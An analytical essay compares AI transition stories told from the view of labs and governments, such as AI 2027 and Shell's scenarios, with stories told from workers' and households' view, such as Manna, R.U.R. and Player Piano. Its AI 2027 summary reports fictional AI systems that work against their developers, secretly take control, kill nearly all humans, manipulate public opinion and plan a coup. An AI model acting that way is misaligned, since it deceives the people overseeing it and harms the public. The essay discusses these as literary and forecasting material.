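# Whose point of view AI transition stories take: labs and governments, or workers and households

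## Two ways of telling the AI transition, and the terms needed to compare them

AI transition stories are narratives about how society gets from today's artificial intelligence to far more capable systems. Some are forecasts with dates and estimates, and others are novels, plays and films. They differ in how fast change comes, how it ends, and the vantage point they take. A vantage point is the social position of the people whose knowledge, choices and daily life the reader follows. One common vantage point is inside AI companies and national governments. Another is among the workers, families and towns that live with those institutions' decisions.

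An invented example, which comes from no published story, shows the difference.

The board of an AI company meets in April to decide whether to release an agent that does the work of an insurance claims clerk for $300 a month. A rival plans to launch a similar product in June. The company has enough cash for fourteen months, and a senator's office has written to ask about job losses. After two hours the board votes seven to two to release the agent in May.

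In September a claims clerk in a town of 30,000 people comes home and tells her husband that her office will not replace the two colleagues who left over the summer and is cutting her week to 24 hours. They put off buying a new boiler. Their son, who had applied for a trainee post in the same office, gets an email saying the scheme has closed.

The two accounts don't contradict each other. Readers of the boardroom version learn that two directors voted no, so the release could have gone otherwise, but they learn nothing about the boiler. The household version shows what one family lost because of the release, including a job that nobody ever held, but not who made the decision or why it came in May.

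### Who speaks and who perceives

Literary theory calls part of this difference "focalization", a term the French critic Gérard Genette coined in 1972. His theory separates two questions that earlier critics had treated as one: who speaks, and who sees? Burkhard Niederhoff's handbook entry *Focalization* discusses the opening of Dickens's *Great Expectations*, where the answers differ. The adult Pip speaks, in elaborate and ironic language, but the thoughts are mostly those of the small boy he once was, who draws fanciful conclusions about his dead relatives from the shape of their tombstones. The boy is mostly the focal character, the person whose perceptions limit what the reader learns and who need not be the narrator. Niederhoff cautions that the two roles aren't fully separate here, since the adult's knowledge also colours the passage.

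Genette distinguished three cases by comparing what the narrator tells with what a character knows. The claims clerk can serve for all of them.

- Zero focalization (narrator > character): an all-knowing narrator tells more than any character knows, and could put the board's vote and the postponed boiler in the same paragraph.
- Internal focalization (narrator = character): the narrator tells only what one character knows. The clerk hears about her hours and never about the vote.
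- External focalization (narrator < character): the narrator reports outward behaviour and tells less than the character knows. A woman comes in, puts an envelope on the table and turns the heating down, and the reader has to work out why.

Even an all-knowing narrator has a vantage point. Genette defined focalization as a selection of information, and a narrator who can show any scene still has to choose which ones to show. The narrator also chooses whose decisions change the plot. A clerk can get ten pages and still be part of the setting if a board's vote changes the ending but nothing she does (joining a union, voting, quitting) could change it.

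Omissions are also harder to notice in an all-knowing account. Readers expect a story that follows one clerk to leave things out, and they allow for it. When an all-knowing account leaves out households, readers may assume that nothing important happened to them.

### How a scenario forecast differs from fiction

A scenario forecast is a narrative of future events, with dates, that its author presents as plausible and supports with estimates. It is an insider scenario if its main actors are AI companies, heads of government and security officials. A household story is fiction told from the point of view of workers, family members or residents who have no say over AI development. Comparing an insider scenario with a household story therefore means comparing a forecast with fiction as well as comparing two points of view.

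The two ways of telling the transition differ first in purpose. In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, complained that most authors write stories backwards, starting from an ending and arranging events to reach it. Real events unfold forwards and aren't arranged to entertain, so he tried to write forwards too. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that assumption, and so on up to 2026.

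In the language of probability, each year's account is conditional on the years before it, and the chance that the whole story comes true is the product of the steps:

P(2022) × P(2023 given 2022) × … × P(2026 given 2022 to 2025)

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five accounts has a 70% chance of being broadly right if the earlier ones were right. The whole story then has a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance of being broadly right. A careful author can therefore think every step is likely and the full story unlikely. Kokotajlo expected the world to diverge quickly from his text. He asked critics with hindsight to produce a trajectory of their own, written in 2021, that was as detailed as his and more accurate.

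The evidence differs too. Kokotajlo and his co-authors cite trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback for *AI 2027*, the 2025 sequel to that post, in a summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Novelists don't have to list their evidence. Kurt Vonnegut drew on his time at General Electric for his novel about automation, and readers can judge whether his engineers behave like real ones, but the novel gives them no estimate to check.

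Readers can judge a forecast's success by comparing it with later events. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) did this for the 2021 post and found it mostly right. It also listed misses: the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as Kokotajlo had predicted; AI reached the predicted milestone in the negotiation game Diplomacy about three years early; and the predicted wave of AI propaganda did not arrive. Alexander was not a neutral judge, since he had helped write the sequel, but the comparison is still a sensible way to assess a forecast. It would not be a sensible way to assess Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a Czech play of 1920 that reached American readers in an English version of 1923. In the play, a scientist discovers artificial living matter in 1932, and readers don't think less of Čapek because this never happened.

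### Displacement, legitimacy, elite bargaining and leverage

Both kinds of story deal with four things that everyday speech tends to blur.

Displacement is the loss of work, hours, pay or career prospects because AI does the task, including the loss of jobs that employers would otherwise have offered. A translator whose agency now sends her machine drafts to correct, at half the old rate, has been displaced even though she still has her job.

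Legitimacy is the extent to which people accept that decision-makers have the right to decide. A tenant may hate the colour the residents' committee chose for the stairwell and still pay his share of the paint, because he had a vote. If one neighbour had picked the same colour alone, the tenant might well refuse to pay.

Elite bargaining means deals among company leaders, officials and rival states over who controls AI and who gains from it. For example, a governor might offer a company cheap electricity for a data centre in return for a new office in the state capital, and residents may not hear of the deal until construction starts.

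Leverage is the loss or disruption that a group can cause by withdrawing work, votes, purchases or consent. Bus drivers can disrupt a city by staying at home. If the buses drove themselves, the same walkout would have no effect, although the drivers would still have their votes. A population may regard a decision as illegitimate but have no leverage over the people who made it.

### Strategic scenarios, from Kahn to Kokotajlo

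The strategic scenario developed around Cold War military planning. Herman Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research body, from 1947 to 1959. He later directed the Hudson Institute, which produced political, economic and military scenarios. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Kahn, Herman*, many thought his kind of analysis cold-blooded and too narrowly based.

In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) defined scenarios as attempts to describe a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. The analyst looks for branching points that depend on "critical choices". This definition does not confine the method to leaders, and Kahn said that a scenario could trace the future of "some group or class". Two of his remarks explain why scenarios still tend to take the leaders' view. He conceded that scenarios may do little or nothing for possibilities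 outside their focus. He also held that a scenario, to seem plausible, must match what analysts and policy-makers believe about how decision-makers and others behave. If policy-makers do not expect a town or a trade union to alter events, they will find a scenario in which one does implausible, whatever its merits.

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell took up scenario planning around 1970. Pierre Wack, who led much of the work, wrote for the company's most senior executives. Harvard Business Review (2013) observed that this type of scenario planning was never really about prediction. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) described how his team studied oil producers, consumers and companies as "characters on the stage". They sorted the producing countries by the size of their reserves and by their ability to spend oil income usefully. No country had plenty of both, so no country with large reserves had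 a strong reason to pump as much as the forecasts required. The team concluded that producers would hold back oil and that prices would jump.

The consumers in this story were importing countries such as Japan and the United States, but ordinary people did enter the analysis at one point. One of the 1972 scenarios avoided an oil shortage by assuming some ten years of low economic growth. Wack's team judged it implausible, partly because neither citizens nor governments in industrialised countries would accept rising unemployment. An insider scenario can thus treat the public's likely reaction as a serious constraint without including any household as a character or showing how people live.

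Wack also judged success differently from a forecaster. The 1972 scenarios placed the supply disruption in 1975, and it came in the autumn of 1973. His concern was that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had acted on the warning. He concluded that the main aim of scenarios should be to change how managers saw the world.

Shell still works this way. Its *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) added a scenario called Surge, in which AI raises productivity and sets off a wave of growth. *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) keeps Surge and describes the scenarios as a means to "stretch management". None of the 2026 report's five key messages concerns employment, which is unsurprising for an energy company.

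Kokotajlo's 2021 post, *What 2026 looks like*, is the same kind of story, with more dates and a public challenge to critics. It has no focal character. The narrator knows what goes on inside the laboratories, and the actors are technology companies, the American and Chinese governments, propagandists and AI safety researchers. Displaced workers appear in a parenthesis in the 2026 section, as the losers in a process the post describes as "not that different from what happened many times in history". The post gives far more space to the public as targets of AI propaganda than as workers.

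### Automation fiction, from *R.U.R.* to the present

One might expect fiction to supply the missing view from below. Its two best-known early treatments of automation do so only in part.

*R.U.R.* opens in the head office of a factory that makes artificial workers, where the general manager is dictating replies to orders for 5,000 and 15,000 Robots. His colleagues explain the economics to a visitor, Helena. A Robot sells for $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, and replaces two and a half workmen. They say that factories that do not buy Robots will fail. When Helena asks whether the factories will get rid of all their workmen, the business manager answers, "Of course." Alquist, the company's builder, objects that workers everywhere will be unemployed. The general manager agrees, then promises a world without poverty in which people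 live only to perfect themselves.

The second act takes place ten years later in Helena's drawing room. She recalls that workers in America revolted and smashed the Robots, that people armed the Robots against the rebels, and that governments then turned Robots into soldiers. The general manager calls these "passing troubles". Later the servant Nana sounds out a newspaper report that Robot infantry have fired on a crowd in Madrid. A play is by nature close to external focalization, since the audience gets only speech and behaviour. But Čapek set the scenes in rooms that belong to management, so the audience learns only second-hand that workers have lost their leverage, first in the factories and then in the streets.

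Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) makes a similar choice. During a war, American managers and engineers learn to run factories with almost no workers. Ten years later, the riots are over and thousands have gone to jail under anti-sabotage laws. Vonnegut mentions the riots and jailings in the subordinate clauses of a sentence whose main clause is "Doctor Paul Proteus was petting a cat in his office." Proteus manages the Ilium Works. A river divides his town, and few people on either side have any reason but curiosity to cross the bridge.

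The article *Kurt Vonnegut's Player Piano* credits a foreign visitor, the Shah of Bratpuhr, with correctly seeing the citizens as "Takaru", or slaves. The Shah leads six million people, so this is another leader's judgement of the workers' condition, not the workers' own account. A story can therefore be fiction without taking the point of view of workers or households. Neither *R.U.R.* nor *Player Piano* is a household story in the strict sense, because the main characters help to run the system.

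Later writers and film-makers told stories from further down the hierarchy. Marshall Brain's novella *Manna* (2003), for example, begins with a fast-food worker directed by software. Graham's essay *Work in the Future* (2026) discusses several short films set in workplaces. In *The Chef* (2021), an old cook trains a humanoid robot while his young assistant looks on, and the assistant later joins the crowd that destroys it. In *Seniors 3000* (2022), an office worker loses her job because she cannot manage the new copier. Other stories keep the older position, higher in the hierarchy. Frederik Pohl's *Midas World* (1983) includes a congressman who campaigns against a robot and fails to notice that many of his constituents are now robots too.

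### What texts, data and experiments can test

Readers can establish by close reading whose point of view a story takes, whose choices matter, and which events are only reported from offstage. They can check, for example, that the American workers' revolt in *R.U.R.* happens between the acts. But the story is not enough to tell them whether real workers would revolt, or whether real managers would dismiss the revolt.

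Labour statistics and household surveys can show whether hours, pay and hiring fell where employers adopted AI. Jobs that were never offered are harder to measure because there are no dismissals to count, so researchers have to estimate how much hiring would have happened without AI. Polls, protests and published agreements show whether people objected and whether leaders then changed course, though leaders may have had other reasons for doing so.

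An experiment could test how a story affects its readers, which neither a text nor a labour survey can show. An experimenter could randomly assign people to read either the boardroom or the household version of the claims-clerk story, then ask both groups what they would want a government to do. Role-play exercises put people in the position of a minister or a chief executive to see what they choose under pressure. Both methods record real behaviour, but without real stakes, and an opinion recorded an hour after reading may not last until an election.

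## The public and the decision-makers in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 until its AI systems are better than people at every mental task. It is an insider scenario, because the characters whose choices change the plot are company executives, the President, security officials and their Chinese counterparts. Workers and voters appear regularly but briefly, so readers can see what role they play in a story told from the insiders' point of view.

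OpenBrain uses AI to speed up AI research, and each of its systems, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, helps build the next. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and China's leading company stays a few months behind. In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. Someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times* in October, and a committee votes on whether to keep using the system. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, and in 2030 a later AI kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds successors that follow human orders, and the United States comes to dominate a world government.

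### How the authors wrote it

Most of AI 2027's authors came from AI research, forecasting or policy. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, Eli Lifland was a leading competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean had held a fellowship in AI policy and was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The fifth author, Scott Alexander, is a blogger. Lifland described the division of work in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined around the middle of that year. Dean forecast computing power and security. Alexander spent the least time on the project but rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging.

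The authors wrote forwards, asking after each period what would happen next, as Kokotajlo had in 2021. This time, they scrapped the draft when they reached an ending and started again, many times. This process produced the race ending. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same branching point but looked for the most likely route to a future in which humans stay in control. They therefore wrote that ending partly backwards, a habit Kokotajlo had criticised in 2021.

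According to its web edition, *AI 2027* also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a form of wargame, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. It doesn't mention labour economists, trade unionists or employers outside the AI industry, though the authors may have consulted some. But a person who works on AI governance, when asked what happens next, will probably think first of what governments and AI companies will do.

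### Who knows and who decides

In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, and only a "silo" of insiders, along with several Chinese spies, knows what the system can do. In a footnote, AI 2027 puts the silo at 200 people from OpenBrain and 50 officials. The OpenBrain group is made up of 140 people who work on making the AI more capable, 25 on security and monitoring, 15 on preparing for dangerous abilities, 10 on alignment (making the AI's goals match those its developers intend) and 10 executives. The officials are 15 from the White House, 10 each from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, and 5 from the government's AI Safety Institute. That accounts for all 50, so none of them come from Congress or the Labor Department.

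Few people make the decisions in AI 2027. After the leak in October, the government and OpenBrain set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. Its members vote 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending. If the same ten people vote in both endings, two of them changing sides determines whether humans survive or go extinct. AI 2027 doesn't say who the ten are or how any of them votes.

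In the slowdown ending, a larger committee takes over in November 2027. It has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets the AI's goals and rules. Its members wonder whether the rules should balance everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, but they mostly avoid the question.

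OpenBrain also depends on a much larger group in January 2027. It pays people to record themselves doing long tasks, so that Agent-2 can learn from the recordings. The authors work out the cost in a footnote:

20,000 full-time equivalents × $100 an hour × 2,000 hours a year = $4 billion a year

That is $200,000 a year for each full-time job, and there are 80 times as many of these workers as people in the silo. AI 2027 never says who the workers are, whether they know what the recordings are for, or what they do when the contract ends. It also doesn't discuss whether they have any leverage. They may have some, since OpenBrain needs the recordings, but perhaps the company could easily replace anyone who refused.

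### Every appearance of workers and the public

The two endings of AI 2027 share the same text up to the committee's vote in October 2027. Workers and members of the public appear in that shared text in the following ways.

- Mid-2025: AI agents begin to change the work of programmers and researchers. Most shoppers are reluctant to let an agent buy things unsupervised.
- Early 2026: "Savvy people" automate routine parts of their jobs.
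- Late 2026: AI takes some jobs and creates others. The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal. Many workers fear that their jobs will go next, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. The stock market has risen 30% in a year.
- January 2027: Paid workers record themselves for Agent-2.
- May 2027: The President's advisers discuss whether an economic crisis is coming. OpenBrain has not released its best systems, which puts off any job losses.
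- June 2027: OpenBrain's own researchers work ever longer hours to keep up with their AIs.
- July 2027: OpenBrain releases a cheap remote worker, Agent-3-mini, and companies almost stop hiring new programmers. OpenBrain's net approval is −35% (25% approve, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure). One American in ten considers an AI a close friend.
- August 2027: The White House officials "placate the public" with job training and unemployment insurance and point to the booming stock market. Then they turn to the arms race. OpenBrain's net approval is falling towards −40%.
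- October 2027: The leak sets off a backlash, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. Unemployment has risen by one percentage point in a year, and economists disagree about AI's effects.

In the race ending, the public appears five more times.

- November 2027: Most Americans favour negotiating with China. The President doesn't.
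- December 2027: People enjoy a hopeful holiday season, with a booming economy and new apps.
- 2028: People lose their jobs, but the AI in government manages the change so well that they are "happy to be replaced". Some move to new industrial zones for very high pay.
- 2029: People either pretend to do their old jobs or live on a luxurious basic income. Those who are still afraid can watch AI-made entertainment or complain online.
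- 2030: The AI kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

The slowdown ending gives them more space.

- October 2027: Public pressure helps to produce the vote to slow down. Activists talk about a basic income, and people can't agree on exactly what their complaint is. Congress passes a few payments for displaced workers, similar to those of the COVID pandemic.
- February 2028: Job losses accelerate, and populists of left and right demand stricter controls.
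- March 2028: AI is the first thing on voters' minds, and "mostly they want it to stop". OpenBrain's net approval is about −20%. Every presidential candidate supports a safety net for people who lose their jobs.
- May and June 2028: Both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job. Factories recruit new shifts of workers, and AIs watch them through cameras and tell them how to install each part.
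- July 2028: The public welcomes a treaty with China and feels optimistic about AI for the first time in years.
- September 2028: Voters at town hall meetings ask the Vice President who controls the AIs. His answer is vague, and it mostly satisfies them.
- October 2028: People are again "happy to be replaced".
- November 2028: The Vice President wins the election easily.
- 2029: Poverty ends, wealth inequality soars, and people live on makeshift government jobs or a basic income. However rich they get, they remain below the "tiny circle" who control the AIs.
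- 2030: Protesters in China demand democracy. The protests turn into a bloodless coup, which American and Chinese AIs had been planning for years.

### What readers learn from inside

A story about the protesters or the junior programmers could hardly show how far OpenBrain's private systems are ahead of its public ones. Agent-3 exists in March 2027, but customers get only the weaker Agent-3-mini, and not until July. Agent-4 exists by September, and the public first hears of it from the leak in October. A programmer who can't find work in July can try Agent-3-mini, but she can't know that within two months OpenBrain will have a system better at AI research than any human.

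AI 2027 explains why the public knows less about AI than the decision-makers do. OpenBrain's systems are best at AI research, so the company gains more by using them than by selling them. OpenBrain also cites the danger of such systems as grounds for keeping the public uninformed. Each private system then speeds up work on the next, so the public's picture of AI gets more and more out of date. Voters and unions would be responding to products while officials plan for systems those voters have never heard of.

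In AI 2027, the size of the gap between what companies have and what the public sees depends on an early decision to put one American company clearly ahead for most of the story. Lifland told AXRP that this had seemed the natural assumption in early 2024, when OpenAI was probably in the lead. The race looked closer by the time of publication, but changing the number of leading companies would have meant rewriting the whole scenario. He now thinks a close race is more likely and expects that it would narrow the gap. A close race might also reduce the chance that a few people end up with all the power, though distrust between companies could make it more reckless.

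Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that an AI company could keep its progress inside a silo at all. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which presents only his own views, Harms argues that companies have to show off their models to attract staff and investors, and that employees and chief executives love to talk about success. If he is right, the public would know much more in mid-2027 than it does in the scenario, and might react sooner.

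The inside view also shows how elites bargain. In February 2027 the President considers nationalising OpenBrain but drops the idea on the advice of technology industry leaders. In July rival American companies ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain already has the President's support. In August the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. The government would take the rivals' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. AI 2027 says this would be extremely difficult legally and politically if the rivals' chief executives resisted, and suggests that the government might win their cooperation by giving them a role.

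In the slowdown ending, the President makes that deal. The government shuts down the advanced AI projects of the five leading rivals and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals' chief executives agree not to sue and accept token payments. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain, and the executives share power with officials in its new leadership. Outsiders would probably see the merger as an emergency measure, but company leaders are also trading their data centres for a say over the most powerful AI in the world. A household would learn of the merger from the news and might never hear the terms.

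In the same chapter, a few of the leaders think about taking over the world by giving the AI secret loyalties. Some could do it but have scruples, and others hold back because they fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. Members of the committee can read one another's conversations with the AI, so none of them can easily use it to plot against the rest. The public plays no part in these checks among insiders.

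### A public of moods and percentages

AI 2027 names none of its invented characters, not even the President, but it describes the thoughts and motives of individual decision-makers. The President worries that the AIs are flattering him as other people do before they betray him. The Chinese leader distrusts software companies and would rather build factories. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral while steering the committee towards a compromise. The public, by contrast, appears as a group that is suspicious, restless, angry, mollified or optimistic, and its views are usually given as a percentage. No union calls a strike, no town loses its main employer, and no group of workers puts forward a plan that officials have to answer. The only private citizen named as enjoying the new world is the investor Peter Thiel, who gets a flying car.

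The job figures for October 2027 don't show what happened to most of the workers affected. AI does a quarter of the jobs that were remote in 2024, yet unemployment has risen by only one percentage point. If, for illustration, one American job in five was remote in 2024, AI has taken over the equivalent of 5% of all jobs, and most of the people affected must have found other work, stopped looking, or kept a job in which AI now does the tasks. AI 2027 mentions that AI has created some new jobs, but doesn't say whether they pay as well or go to the same people. The unemployment rate would count a displaced bookkeeper as employed even if she now worked half the hours at a garden centre.

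AI 2027's fullest picture of displacement from a worker's point of view is set inside OpenBrain. By June 2027 most of its human staff can't contribute anything useful. Some sit and watch their AIs improve. The best researchers still propose ideas, but an AI replies that it tested the idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising. These researchers exhaust themselves, knowing that "these are the last few months that their labor matters." The passage describes losing one's usefulness well, but it describes the experience of some of the people with the least reason to fear for their income.

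AI 2027 says that people are "happy to be replaced" and credits skilful management by AI, fast economic growth and generous politicians, but it shows no displaced worker who is glad, or who isn't. The claim appears in both endings, almost word for word. In the slowdown ending, the AI managing the transition obeys the committee, while in the race ending it is secretly taking control and will leave its successor free to kill everyone. Displaced workers in 2028 couldn't tell from their own lives which ending they were in, so a household story might describe their relief accurately and miss the danger completely.

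### Does public pressure change the outcome?

Public anger helps to save humanity in the slowdown ending, which seems to contradict the idea that the public hardly matters in this scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the committee votes to slow down because of "immense public pressure" as well as its members' own fear of the AI.

But the leak, the backlash and the subpoenas from Congress all come before the story splits, so they precede the race vote as well. Unless the pressure is stronger in one branch, which AI 2027 doesn't say, it can't explain the slowdown vote on its own. AI 2027 also doesn't separate the pressure from the members' own fears. Harms is sceptical for another reason, writing in the MIRI piece that if 20% of Americans name AI as the most important problem, the vast majority still aren't taking it seriously. That reading seems too harsh, because the poll asks people for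 the most important problem, and 20% is enough to put AI at the top of the list in the slowdown ending.

Public opinion also has some influence on other decisions. Worry about job losses is one of three reasons the government tightens its control over OpenBrain in October 2027. In 2028 the committee gives both parties equal access to AI campaign advice, partly because its members expect Congress, the public and the courts would object to unequal access, and partly because someone might blow the whistle. Voter support also helps bring about the treaty with China.

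In the race ending of AI 2027, the President ignores the majority that wants talks with China. In the slowdown ending, most voters in March 2028 want AI to stop, but two months later the President announces superhuman AI and OpenBrain releases a version to the public. The public isn't told that this version has instructions to improve how people feel about AI. If legitimacy means acceptance, it rises during 2028, since the Vice President's poll numbers recover and the treaty is popular. But voters know very little about the committee they have come to accept, and an AI has been trying to change their opinions.

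One protest succeeds outright. In October 2027 the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off after "intense employee protests". AI 2027 records no effect from the march of 10,000 people in Washington a year earlier. It also doesn't explain why the White House gives in to the employees. Their leverage probably doesn't come from the company needing them, since by June most of them have nothing useful to contribute.

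The public in the scenario can sometimes change how fast leaders move and what compensation they offer, but it never gains a say in who sits on the committee.

### The thriller charge and the authors' replies

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, makes the best-known version of the complaint that the scenario is really a techno-thriller. He calls it an effective work of fiction that looks like science because it comes with interactive graphs and citations, and argues that it persuades readers mainly through storytelling, not forecasting. In one of his examples, the scenario presents Agent-3 from the viewpoint of the President and his advisers instead of explaining how it works. They have seen it in a briefing and agree that human-level AI is probably imminent, which inclines readers to believe in the system because important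 people do.

This description is fair to that scene but less fair to the whole publication. AI 2027 suggests in separate boxes how Agent-3's memory and training would work, and it includes its forecasting models as supplements. Marcus himself calls the supplement on superhuman coding thoughtful.

Marcus also argues that the story is improbable. If it needs eight independent things to happen, each with a 5% chance, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. That result depends on both assumptions. The steps are not independent, because a company with excellent AI researchers is more likely to make the next breakthrough. At 70% a step, the figure used earlier to illustrate Kokotajlo's 2021 post, the chance of all eight would be about 6%. AI 2027 never claims that its exact sequence of events is likely. Marcus makes a stronger point when he warns that vivid detail, such as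 a scene in the White House, leads people to overestimate how probable a story is.

Marcus's last objection concerns the effect on powerful readers. Vice President JD Vance has said that he read the scenario. Marcus thinks that a tale of imminent superintelligence helps AI companies raise money, and that a plot built on rivalry with China encourages hawks in both countries. *AI 2027* would then speed up the race its authors want to slow. The web edition states that it aims for accuracy, recommends nothing, and doesn't endorse many of the choices in either ending, including the hopeful one. This answers a charge of advocacy, but it doesn't determine how officials will read the story.

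Harms likes the dramatic language but complains that events run too smoothly, without the shocks that usually upset plans. He suggests tariffs on chips, a terrorist attack, a war, a criminal chief executive and drastic regulation by Congress. A general strike would fit the list well, but even a critic who wants more disruption doesn't include one.

Lifland gave the fullest reply to such criticisms in the AXRP interview. He said that a scenario feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument, and that more people read it to the end. He accepted that every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. He agreed that AI 2027 probably included too few strange events, but pointed out that each one would have given critics another improbable detail to attack. The authors wrote two endings partly to avoid seeming too sure of extinction. They also tried to write a safer version of the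 good ending, with more time to solve alignment, but couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic. Lifland was pleased with the response to the scenario overall, but disappointed that so few people had written good alternatives.

The interview doesn't cover how thinly AI 2027 portrays the public. None of the interview's listed topics concerns jobs or public opinion. When Lifland summarises the plot, he mentions the leak to the *New York Times* as a source of pressure, but no job losses, protests or election.

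AI 2027 gives the public little space, and the best defence of that choice is the speed of events. OpenBrain goes from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. Unions and political parties can't organise much in nine months, so a realistic story might have to keep them in the background. This defence is weaker if the change takes longer. Lifland's own median for the step from automated coding to superintelligence is two years, and he puts the chance that it takes more than about ten years at roughly one in five. Ten years would include at least two presidential elections and give workers time to build the organisations and make the plans that the scenario lacks.

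## Fiction about displaced workers, families and towns

In *AI 2027*, people who lose their jobs are "happy to be replaced", but readers never meet any of them. Household stories start with someone who has lost a job and usually leave out the company's board, the President and the race with China. For both kinds of story, it is useful to ask who knows what is happening, who decides, what people lose, and what they can do about it.

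### How *Manna* manages a fast-food worker

Marshall Brain's *Manna*, published in 2003, begins in 2010 at a Burger-G restaurant in Cary, North Carolina, where the fifteen-year-old narrator works for spending money. The chain has been losing customers because of badly run restaurants, so it has installed software, also called Manna, to do the managers' job more consistently.

The software uses data from the cash registers to predict when the bins will fill up and the toilets will need cleaning. It tracks who is at work through the time clock, and customers can press a button to report a problem. It assigns tasks one at a time from a list of hundreds. A synthesised voice in a headset tells a worker called Jane, for instance, to put a warning cone outside the toilets. She does it and says "OK", and the voice tells her to prop the door open. She says "OK" again, and it sends her for the bucket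 and mop. The headset tracks her location, and when she finishes, the software may send a colleague to check the mirrors.

The narrator finds the voice creepy for a day or so, then rather likes it, because it never shouts at him and he can get through a shift without thinking. His father, an airline pilot, comes in for lunch and is appalled. "Good Lord, you are nothing but a piece of a robot," he says. The narrator has no time to argue because the voice is counting down his break.

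Workers' performance nearly doubles. By 2012 Burger-G has cut more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers, which saves nearly $100 million a year. Leaner staffing and higher productivity save another $150 million. The chain has about 1,000 restaurants with some 50 workers each, so the savings come to roughly $5,000 per worker. The founder gives himself a raise, but the workers get none of the savings. Rival chains install the software because they can't compete without it, much as factories in *R.U.R.* had to buy Robots.

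In the second chapter, Brain follows the software through three upgrades.

- Version 2.0 phones and emails workers to remind them of their shifts, and calls in a replacement if someone doesn't turn up.
- Version 3.0 can fire people. A man who is late for the third time works normally for half an hour. Then the voice sends him to the back of the restaurant, where a guard is waiting with the papers.
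- Version 4.0 times each task against an industry average. A worker who takes 4 minutes 10 seconds over a job that takes others 3 minutes 30 hears both figures and an instruction to focus. Anyone who is regularly slow loses the job.

Brain doesn't say so, but a rule like this can become stricter without anyone changing it. If five workers take 180, 195, 210, 225 and 240 seconds to clean the same toilets, the average is 210. If the company fires the two slowest, the average falls to 195, and the worker who was exactly average is now slower than average.

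The software's power grows most when employers start to share records. Each company's system can then look up how punctual, fast and tidy an applicant was at the others. When the software phones to ask whether a worker can "help", the worker is expected within ten minutes. Workers can say no, but anyone who does so too often gets fired and, with a bad record, can hardly find work anywhere. Pay falls to the legal minimum, because a worker who leaves can only go to another employer with the same software and the same wage.

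An economist might object that shared records would also identify the best workers, and that employers would compete for them. Brain's story implies that they wouldn't, because the software divides work into such simple steps that a good cleaner is worth little more than any other, and plenty of unemployed people are waiting for jobs. This is plausible for cleaning toilets but less so for surgery, which hospitals in the story also divide among cheaper technicians in headsets.

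About a decade later, the narrator qualifies as a teacher, and computer vision becomes good enough for robots to do physical work. In Brain's account, a chip company sells a vision module for $8,000, and within a few years Burger-G is testing a restaurant where the software directs robots instead of people. Shops, building sites and trucking companies do the same. About half of American workers hold the low-paid service jobs best suited to robots.

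The narrator becomes an administrator and keeps his job longer than most people. One Friday afternoon the software tells him that he is fired. It already has his bank balance, his leases and the fact that all his relatives live in state housing. A robot asks whether he has another job, a host or any other means of support. He says no to each and boards a bus. Brain describes the housing in detail: a windowless brown cube, a five-by-ten-foot room that he shares with a stranger, and meals in 15-minute shifts. He can go for walks, but robots politely turn him back at a certain distance, once claiming there is a rabid dog. If he keeps going, they inject him and he wakes up in his room. Cameras and microphones cover nearly all public space, and the police jail people for even discussing a protest.

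The other half of the novella is set in Brain's Australia Project, a society designed to avoid this concentration of wealth. In his review of the book, Karl Widerquist treats the two halves as a thought experiment in favor of a basic income.

### The same instructions from above and from below

*AI 2027* comes closest to Brain's Burger-G with the factory workers who install parts under an AI's cameras and the people who move to its special economic zones for very high pay. Jane would recognise the arrangement in the factories. But *AI 2027* presents it as fast construction and Brain presents it as somebody's working day, so each includes facts the other leaves out.

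| | *AI 2027* | Brain's *Manna* |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | How fast industry grows | How fast one person must walk and mop |
| Refusal | Not mentioned | Dismissal, then no work anywhere |
| Pay | Very high in the zones | The legal minimum |
| Output | A rapid national build-up of industry | Fuller shelves, cleaner toilets, $250 million saved |
| Purpose | Building a robot economy and competing with China | Consistent service and lower costs |

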